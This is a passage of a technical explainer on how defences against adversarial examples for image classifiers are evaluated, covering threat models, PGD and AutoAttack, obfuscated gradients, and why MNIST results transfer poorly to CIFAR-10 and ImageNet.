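# Testing defences against adversarial examples on MNIST and ImageNet, and the problems of small, self-built evaluation sets

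## What an evaluation of a defence measures

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research is on image classification, where the input is a picture and the error is a wrong label. The change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a network for recognising photographs, change its label for a picture by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

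A defence is a training method, a change to the model or an input-processing step meant to keep the classifier accurate on adversarial examples. The best known is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. To evaluate a defence, a researcher takes test images with known labels, attacks each one, and counts how many the defended classifier still labels correctly.

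Three sets of labelled images recur in these tests. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 × 28 pixels (Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). Of these, 10,000 form the test set. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes, and its test set also has 10,000 images. The version of ImageNet usually used for classification holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers commonly crop or scale to 224 × 224 pixels. Evaluators use its 50,000 validation images because the organisers do not publish the labels of the official test images.

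### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants to achieve, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may change the whole image without limit can defeat any classifier.

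Evaluations usually limit an attacker's changes with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, or as three such numbers if the image is in colour, and papers usually divide these by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can also change every other value in the image by up to 8. A value of 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0.

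In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The usual budget on MNIST is 0.3, which lets the pixel at 120 change to any value from 44 to 196. The budget has a natural ceiling because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

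The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3). Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 size 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But the L2 budget would let an attacker change only one value by half the brightness range, which the L-infinity budget forbids. A score under one norm therefore cannot replace a score under the other, and the choice of ε matters even within one norm. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied ε around the leaderboard's value under the L-infinity norm, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

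An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker, called the target label. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so untargeted attacks are the stricter test of a defence. On ImageNet, though, some wrong labels hardly matter, such as "Doberman" for a German shepherd. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give this example in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and they used targeted attacks on ImageNet for that reason.

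A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker cannot inspect the model and has to work from its outputs to queries or from a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that designers should expect the workings of a system to become known.

### Robust accuracy, and why nobody computes it exactly

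Write f for the classifier, xᵢ for the i-th of N test images, yᵢ for its correct label and δ for a perturbation. Then

robust accuracy = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where xᵢ + δ must still be a valid image. In words, it is the share of images for which no permitted change alters the correct label. Making no change at all is among the permitted options, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as lost, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly.

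Papers also report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal, but the denominator varies. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 360 of those 900. Robust accuracy under that attack is 54%. Dividing by the 900 correctly labelled images gives a success rate of 40%, and dividing by all 1,000 gives 36%.

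Testing every permitted change to an image is infeasible. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives roughly 10^3780 permitted versions of a single image. Random sampling would almost certainly miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

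One can instead reason about the network itself. Most image classifiers contain units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If one knew which case held for each unit, the network would reduce to linear algebra, and checking an image would be easy. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm's running time is sure to stay manageable as the network grows. In practice, their own method avoids considering the two cases separately for most units. They used it to verify properties of aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLUs each, vastly fewer than image classifiers can have.

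Nine years of progress have eased this limit but not removed it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of α,β-CROWN, the winning program, on six fairly small networks trained with the aim of making proofs possible. The program had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It ran out of time on 5% of the tasks overall and on 14.33% for one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. It certified 60.28% of the images for that network, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

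For larger models, evaluators use attacks instead. An attack is a search for a permitted change that produces a wrong label. If the search succeeds, the defence has failed on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered picture. If it fails, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. Because an attack may miss images that can be broken, the score it yields is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues make the same complaint about current benchmarks, where readers can't tell from a high score alone whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

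### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Most attacks use the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's loss (its measure of error). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, θ is the model's parameters and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image. Each pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. FGSM takes little compute and can sharply reduce an undefended network's accuracy. Mądry and colleagues report that the accuracy of one MNIST classifier fell from 99.2% to 6.4%. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image, so a full step of ε may overshoot.

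Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Bring back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid range.
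5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is used up, then check the label.

An evaluator may repeat the loop from several random starts and count the defence as having failed on an image if any run succeeds. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel with value 120 could reach 128 in four steps and would then stay there unless the gradient changed sign.

The measured robustness of a defence depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% against PGD with twenty steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

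PGD still leaves the evaluator to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take those choices away. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD-CE is an untargeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, for 100 steps.
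2. Targeted APGD-DLR works the same way with a different loss, a ratio of differences between the model's raw scores. It tries nine target labels in turn, the nine wrong labels that the model rates highest.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

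The second and third attacks use target labels only to guide the search. Any perturbation within the budget that produces a wrong label counts as a success, so AutoAttack as a whole is an untargeted test.

Using several kinds of attack can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, Square Attack cut it to 20.44%, and the full AutoAttack set cut it to 18.50%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers and measured lower accuracy under attack than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. Some of the original figures came from only part of a test set, which explains a little of the gap but hardly drops of that size. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but it too gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. The attack sets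 that Scionis and colleagues assembled in 2026 matched or beat it on 10 of 13 models under the L-infinity norm, judged over a range of budgets.

### When the gradient misleads

A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack cannot find them because the defence has made the gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients. Some defences process the input with a step that has no usable derivative. Others add randomness, so that each gradient points in a different direction, or pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

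Rounding error can make an attack fail, so that a defence looks stronger than it is. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy against APGD-CE but only 40.22% against the whole of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein traced APGD-CE's failure to the network's raw scores, which were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made ordinary PGD work much better.

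The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence under test. If a defence cleans the image with a non-differentiable filter whose output closely resembles its input, the attacker can run the filter as normal but compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to examine nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Their paper also lists signs of obfuscated gradients that can appear in a results table, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

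### The evaluator's choices

Even after the threat model and attack are fixed, a defence's score depends on decisions about the test images, starting with the choice of dataset. When a defence claimed robustness on both MNIST and a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one.

The number of images tested depends heavily on the computation required, because AutoAttack can need several thousand passes through the network for a single image. Croce and Hein used the whole test set for most of their models but 1,000 images for ImageNet. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images.

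Athalye and colleagues chose their ImageNet images at random. For one benchmark in the verification competition, by contrast, the designers removed the CIFAR-10 images that PGD could break and those that a simple method could already prove safe, then sampled 100 per model from the rest. This is a sensible way to find hard problems for a verifier, but robust accuracy on those 100 images could not be used to estimate robust accuracy on the full test set.

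A targeted test also needs target labels, and the choice of labels affects how hard the attacker's task is. Athalye and colleagues chose them at random, whereas AutoAttack uses the wrong labels that the model scores highest.

Finally, the evaluator compares the result with other people's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested its models on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, left out the FAB attack and used 40 attack steps instead of 100. Its scores, including those for the baseline models, were about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper used the same settings for every model, so its own comparisons are fair, but a lead of half a point over a leaderboard entry could come entirely from the lighter test.

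## What a result on MNIST can show

Of the three datasets, MNIST takes the least compute to test on, and defences have scored highest on it. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that kept 89.3% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% at ε = 8/255, a perturbation limit about a tenth as large. Much of that gap comes from the pixels of the digit images, so a high MNIST score is weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

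Testing on MNIST takes little computation, which is an advantage. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and one further layer of 1,024 units. The strongest attack in the paper ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. That makes 2,000 gradient computations per image and 20 million for the whole test set, which a single graphics card can manage on a network this small. The extra steps and starts mattered, because 40 steps from one start left accuracy at 93.2%, almost four points higher than the strongest attack did.

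### Where the digits came from

The digits in MNIST come from a collection of handwritten characters that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released in the early 1990s. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training part, and 500 high-school students wrote the test part, which was much harder to recognise. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted new training and test sets that resembled each other, so they put the digits of 250 students into each and filled both up to 60,000 images with digits by Census employees. They then cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because the computers of the time were slow to handle more.

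The other 50,000 test images were lost until *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them. Researchers could then check whether 25 years of reuse had led to overfitting on the official test set. A small convolutional network misclassified 0.82% of the official images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Other kinds of classifier also tended to do slightly worse on the recovered images, but the choice of the best model barely changed. Overfitting to the official images is therefore slight, at least for clean accuracy.

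Yadav and Bottou also found that the order of the test images matters. Students wrote the first 5,001, and only 48 Census employees wrote the remaining 4,999. The employees' digits are neat and contribute little to the total error. An evaluator who attacks only the first 1,000 images to save time is therefore testing only on students' handwriting.

The original NIST images had only black and white pixels. For MNIST, each digit was shrunk to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and placed by its centre of gravity in a 28 × 28 frame. The shrinking made pixels grey where they covered both black and white. A typical MNIST image therefore has a bright stroke with a thin grey edge on a black background, and a margin that is almost always completely black.

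### Why a threshold is such a good defence

Suppose a defence sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1, then passes the result to the classifier. With ε = 0.3, an attacker cannot lift a pixel that starts below 0.2 as far as 0.5, and cannot push one that starts above 0.8 below it. Only values in between are open to attack. Here is a short row of pixels that crosses one stroke:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
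|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Lowest value the attacker can reach | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest value the attacker can reach | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After the threshold, without an attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the threshold, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The attacker controls only pixels 3 and 6. The stroke can become two, three or four pixels wide, but the attacker cannot erase it or draw a new one on the background. The classifier is still not safe, because a digit with 50 grey edge pixels gives the attacker 2⁵⁰ patterns to choose from, and some of them may fool the network. But the attacker can no longer control most of the image, and the classifier keeps almost everything it needs to read the digit.

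Pixel discretization depends on pixel values that fall into well-separated groups. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) plotted the values in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that those in MNIST are very well separated. The colours in CIFAR-10 form no such groups, so wherever a defence puts its thresholds, many pixels will lie close to one.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) puts the argument in mathematical form. In its model of a nearly binary dataset, an image is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. One of the two classes has a typical pattern θ, and the other has the opposite pattern, −θ. Each image is its class's pattern with each value flipped independently with probability ½ − τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), a single training image is enough to learn a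 linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean images.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that if an attacker can shift every value by up to a small ε, a method that learns linear classifiers needs at least on the order of ε²d / log d training images to do much better than guessing. Thresholding the values at zero makes one training image enough again, because no shift smaller than 1 can change the sign of a value, so the threshold restores the original image exactly.

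They proved a different result for a second model, in which the values follow a bell curve around the class pattern. One image is still enough for clean accuracy, but for robustness every learning method, linear or not, needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d images. Real photographs match neither model, but the comparison proves that two datasets can be equally easy to classify and still differ greatly in how hard they are to defend. On MNIST itself, Schmidt and colleagues added only a thresholding layer to an ordinary network. At ε = 0.1, the network came close to the best robustness of the time.

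### What adversarial training learned

Adversarial training produced a threshold in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, though they had not built one in. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer did anything. A filter normally combines neighbouring pixels using a small grid of weights, but each of these three had a single non-zero weight, so it only multiplied each pixel by a constant. Together with the ReLU that follows, it computes ReLU(αx − β), which stays at zero until the pixel value x passes a threshold.

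Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of the network for a public attack challenge and kept one secret. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives approximate values for the secret copy's filters. The first two have a threshold of 0.3 and multiply the amount above it by 0.6 in one filter and 1.34 in the other. The third has a threshold of 0.7 and a multiplier of 0.86.

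The thresholds exactly match the attack budget, so black and white pixels stay distinguishable under any attack within it. An attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, where all three filters still output zero. Lowering a white pixel as far as allowed, to 0.7, reduces the first filter's output from 0.42 to 0.24, which is still clearly positive.

Two experiments gave very different results on how much of the network's robustness comes from this thresholding. Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image. That suggests the thresholds explain little. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used a hard threshold instead. They trained an ordinary network on digits whose pixels they had rounded to 0 or 1, and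 rounded the test images in the same way. It kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3, compared with 0% for the same kind of network without rounding and 88% for the Mądry network. The results probably differ because a ReLU filter still passes on changes to bright pixels, while rounding removes them. Going by the second result, thresholding gives a network most, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training does.

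Mądry and colleagues had concluded that larger networks are more robust. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) objected that the network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, so it did not seem to lack capacity. The later layers used more of their filters, which weakens the objection.

### The same network under other norms

A threshold protects against small changes to many pixels but not against a large change to a few. Schott and colleagues tested several MNIST networks under three norms, using many kinds of attack and keeping the best result for each image. One of the norms, L0, is the number of altered pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

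| Network | Clean | L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Mądry network | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

The attacks altered 12 of the 784 pixels in each image, and the Mądry network misclassified all the images. It did worse in this test than a network with no defence.

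Schott and colleagues' defence, analysis by synthesis (ABS), learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit whose model can best reproduce the image. Rounding the pixels raised its L-infinity score from 8% to 77% and halved its L2 score. The rounded version also slightly adjusts the class scores, but that can hardly explain a 69-point rise. On MNIST, rounding the pixels, which takes one line of code, can therefore determine whether a defence looks ineffective or close to the best available.

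The L2 column also shows that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. When Schott and colleagues attacked the Mądry network with an L2 version of PGD, it kept 88% accuracy. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the network returns and no gradients, cut that to 37%. Mądry and colleagues had relied on PGD for their own L2 test, and their plot implied that an attacker needed a change of size 5 or more for the median image, whereas the Boundary Attack needed only 1.4.

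The thresholds explain why PGD fails. As long as a pixel stays below 0.3, all three filters output zero and the gradient is zero, so PGD gets no signal that increasing the pixel further would have an effect. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* reports the same problem under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. But looking for such filters is no substitute for running a gradient-free attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters in a network and either its robustness or the presence of misleading gradients.

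In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) had already dropped the L-infinity limit. They made adversarial examples on three undefended networks of the same design, using an attack that keeps the L1 and L2 sizes of the changes small, and then tested them on the Mądry network. On 1,000 random test images, up to 98.5% of the targeted attacks and 99.8% of the untargeted attacks succeeded.

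Those rates call for caution because the successful changes had an average L2 size of about 7.7, and Mądry and colleagues remark that changes of size 4.5 can already confuse people. At sizes of about 3, the success rates were 27.4% and 39.9%. Sharma and Chen reply that their changes are far less conspicuous than PGD changes of a similar L-infinity size, because theirs are concentrated on fewer pixels. Neither group tested its claim on human readers.

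Mądry and colleagues claimed that their network was robust within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and none of these results contradicts that. The results do rule out the broader claim that the network recognises digits roughly as people do. The choice of budget also favours the network somewhat. Schott and colleagues point out that its accuracy drops sharply just beyond 0.3, and that the rounded version of ABS would have scored well above it in a test at 0.35.

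Sharma and Chen also repeated the adversarial training with larger budgets. At ε = 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35%, even on clean images, which is exactly what a network scores by answering "1" every time. This looks more like a failure of the training than a limit set by the digits, because a threshold at 0.5 would still tell black from white at ε = 0.4, and the rounded version of ABS withstood changes of up to 0.44 on half of the images. Sharma and Chen instead attribute the collapse to how visible such large changes are.

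### Ten detectors on two datasets

The evidence so far comes mostly from one network. Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed defences, from seven papers, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. All ten were meant to detect adversarial examples. A detector tries to recognise that an image has been altered so that the system can reject it. It does not try to label the image correctly.

For each proposal, they built a targeted attack that had to both fool the classifier and get past the detector with the smallest possible L2 change. Almost all of these attacks succeeded, so they judged each detector by how much it increased the average size of the change. On MNIST, attacking a network with no detector required an average L2 change of 2.05.

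Kernel density estimation did best on MNIST. It measures how close an image lies to training images of the predicted class, using the network's last hidden layer. It raised the average change to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10 it was useless. In 80% of cases the adversarial example looked more typical of its new class than the original photograph did of its own, so no cut-off could separate the two. Carlini and Wagner believe that the method amounts to comparing an image with its nearest neighbours, which was already known to work on MNIST.

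Another detector relied on an artefact of MNIST. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ordered from the most variation to the least. Adversarial digits had unusually large components along the last directions. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black margin, where pixels are zero in nearly every real digit, so the last 74 of the 784 directions account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack changes the margin slightly, which the detector picks up, but an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid those directions. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, there was no such difference between real and adversarial images.

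A third defence looked effective only because it was compared with a weak baseline. Bhagoji and colleagues gave the classifier only the first few principal components of each digit. With 25 components, their network was nearly three times as hard to attack as the same network with all 784. But the network was fully connected, and almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to attack. This mistake is easy to make on MNIST, because even an outdated kind of network reaches 97% accuracy on clean digits.

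One detector is an exception to this pattern. It runs the network many times with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It raised the average change an attack needed from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, less than a factor of two, and about fivefold, to 1.1, on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Relative to an undefended network, it therefore helped more on the photographs, but the defence was still of little use because a change of 1.1 was invisible in them.

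Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing a defence on MNIST alone is not sufficient. Of the defences that had been tested only on MNIST in their own papers, some could not produce an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, and some failed to detect even FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10. The rest withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 even less well than the other defences in the study.

### Changing the pixels and keeping the digits

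MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, including colour, subject and the variety within each class, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) isolated one difference by altering the pixel values of MNIST while leaving the digits readable.

They made one version of the dataset with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, and several with softer edges. To soften an image, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a small window and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which widened the band of grey around the strokes. For each version, they trained one network normally and another with adversarial training, and tested both on that version. All figures are percentages.

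| Version of MNIST | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| Softened, 2 × 2 window | 99.3 | 98.9 | 93.0 |
| Softened, 5 × 5 window | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| Softened, 8 × 8 window | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |

Clean accuracy under ordinary training varies by less than one point across the versions, so they are about equally easy to read, but accuracy under attack varies by fifteen points. The attack was fairly light, at 40 steps, so the last column probably overstates the robustness of every version.

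Ding and colleagues ran the same experiment in the other direction on CIFAR-10 photographs, gradually pushing the colour values towards 0 and 1. At a moderate setting, accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 64.0%, and at a stronger one it reached 79.4%. Rounding every colour value to 0 or 1 gave 79.7%, but it lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 95.0% to 80.3%. On MNIST digits, complete rounding had lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

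Ding and colleagues tested two explanations and rejected both. An attacker has less room to change a pixel at 0 or 1, because values must stay within the valid range. But when they let the attack go outside that range, accuracy on the original digits stayed at 95.1%. Rounding also moves images of different classes further apart, so they reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the classes were as close together as in the version softened with a 5 × 5 window. The network trained on these lower-contrast digits still resisted 98.5% of attacks, compared with 89.6% for the softened ones.

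The thresholding argument is consistent with this last comparison. Shrinking the contrast moved the two pixel values to about 0.1 and 0.9. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can move them only as far as 0.4 and 0.6, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. Softening leaves many pixels close enough to 0.5 for an attacker to push them across it.

A harder dataset of the same size does not automatically solve the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with small greyscale pictures of clothing, adversarially trained networks reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 65.3% under attack. Ding and colleagues then reduced the pictures to outlines, which makes the clothes harder to recognise but the pixels almost binary. Accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%, within a percentage point of clean accuracy on the outlines. Anyone replacing MNIST needs to check the new dataset's distribution of pixel values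 as well as error rates on it.

### What MNIST is still useful for

The objections to MNIST apply to high scores, and low scores are more informative. If an attack breaks a defence on MNIST within the budget its designers named, their claim is false, and the simplicity of the digits does not excuse the failure. Sharma and Chen chose MNIST partly because it is hard to hide a change in a plain greyscale digit, so they expected an attack that managed it to work on colour images too. It is less certain that a defence that fails on MNIST will also fail elsewhere. Budgets on photographs are about ten times smaller, and the dropout detector did relatively better on CIFAR-10.

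MNIST is also convenient for finding mistakes in an attack before spending money on larger models, since evaluators can check their results against published ones. At ε = 0.3, an iterative L-infinity attack should reduce an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy to about 0%, as it did for Schott and colleagues. Against the public Mądry network, PGD should leave accuracy at about 93% with 40 steps, and about 89% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. An evaluator who gets much higher accuracy has probably made an error in the step size, the loss or the pixel scaling.

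The strongest argument for MNIST is that proofs are feasible on it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier under an L-infinity budget. The method turns the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem. Pixel values may vary within the budget, and each ReLU gets an extra variable that is 1 if the unit passes its input on and 0 if it does not. A solver searches for values that make a wrong label score higher than the right one. If it rules out every combination, no adversarial example exists for that image within the budget.

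To reduce the number of combinations, the program first calculates the range of inputs that each ReLU can receive. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative within the budget needs no extra unknown. At ε = 0.1, the method found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. The classifier's robust accuracy at that budget is therefore 95.62%, and no better attack can lower it. Results this complete are still hard to get on photographs, as the unfinished cases in the trial by Ladner and colleagues show.

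Even a guaranteed limit on error depends on the pixel values, though. Ding and colleagues trained networks with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that guarantees an upper limit on the error under attack. The limit was 37.70% on the original MNIST digits but only 3.00% on the rounded digits, which confirms that very high robustness is possible on the rounded digits and is not the product of a weak attack.

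## What a result on ImageNet can show

ImageNet photographs have colours and textures, unlike MNIST's bright strokes on a black background, so a defence cannot score well simply by separating dark pixels from bright ones. A good result on ImageNet is therefore better evidence than a good result on MNIST that a defence works on realistic pictures. But it is harder to interpret, because some of the official labels are doubtful and different models receive different versions of the same photograph. A full test also takes so much computation that researchers rarely run one.

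### Photographs in 1,000 classes

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. An untargeted attacker also has 999 wrong labels to aim for instead of nine. AutoAttack, the standard test, targets nine labels, which cover every wrong label on MNIST or CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet. These nine are usually the easiest to reach, but the search is less complete than on a ten-class dataset.

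Attacks on photographs mostly change brightness, even though colour is the most obvious difference between ImageNet and MNIST. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) attacked 5,000 random ImageNet photographs and split each perturbation into one brightness channel and two colour channels. In every image, the brightness channel changed more than either colour channel. At ε = 0.002, PGD restricted to brightness changes succeeded on 79% to 86% of images, depending on the network, compared with 63% to 70% for ordinary PGD.

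A change in brightness shifts red, green and blue by the same amount, so ordinary PGD could have made it too. If both attacks kept to the same budget, that result means ordinary PGD missed many adversarial examples. A single PGD run can therefore overstate robustness on ImageNet even when the network has no defence that interferes with the attack.

Using the validation images as the test set is risky because a researcher may also train on them. Pestana and colleagues trained their defence, ResUpNet, which cleans the brightness channel before classification, on 40,000 of the 50,000 validation images. They also drew five separate test sets of 5,000 images from the same 50,000. At most two of these sets could fit into the remaining 10,000 images, so at least three contained training images. Their main comparison used one of the five sets, so ResUpNet's score there may be too high.

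### When a "wrong" label is not really wrong

ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Suppose a test contains 50 photographs from each, and nothing in them distinguishes the two classes. One classifier always answers "sunglasses". It gets 50 of the 100 right, and may still get all 50 right under attack. A second classifier gives the two labels almost equal scores. It also gets about 50 right, but an attacker can flip all of those answers with a tiny change to each photograph. Robust accuracy would then be 50% for the first classifier and 0% for the second, although both recognise sunglasses equally well.

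Untargeted attacks on ImageNet therefore produce both serious and trivial errors, which is one reason some evaluators use targeted attacks instead. Another option is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the model's five highest-rated labels. Pestana and colleagues reported it alongside the usual top-1 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy avoids penalising confusion between near-identical classes, but most attacks are designed only to push the correct label out of first place, so a top-5 score under such an attack may be too high.

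Label errors cause a different problem. If a photograph of a lynx is labelled "tabby cat", a classifier that answers "lynx" is marked wrong before any attack begins. If the classifier answers "tabby cat", it is marked right, and an attack that changes its answer to "lynx" counts as a success even though it has corrected the answer.

If 5% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that always recognised the true object, even under attack, would score 95%. The best ImageNet models keep only about 60% accuracy under attack, so label errors do not explain their low scores. Such errors matter more when two models differ by a fraction of a percentage point, because a few doubtful labels could change which one ranks higher.

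### Why the budget is so much smaller than on MNIST

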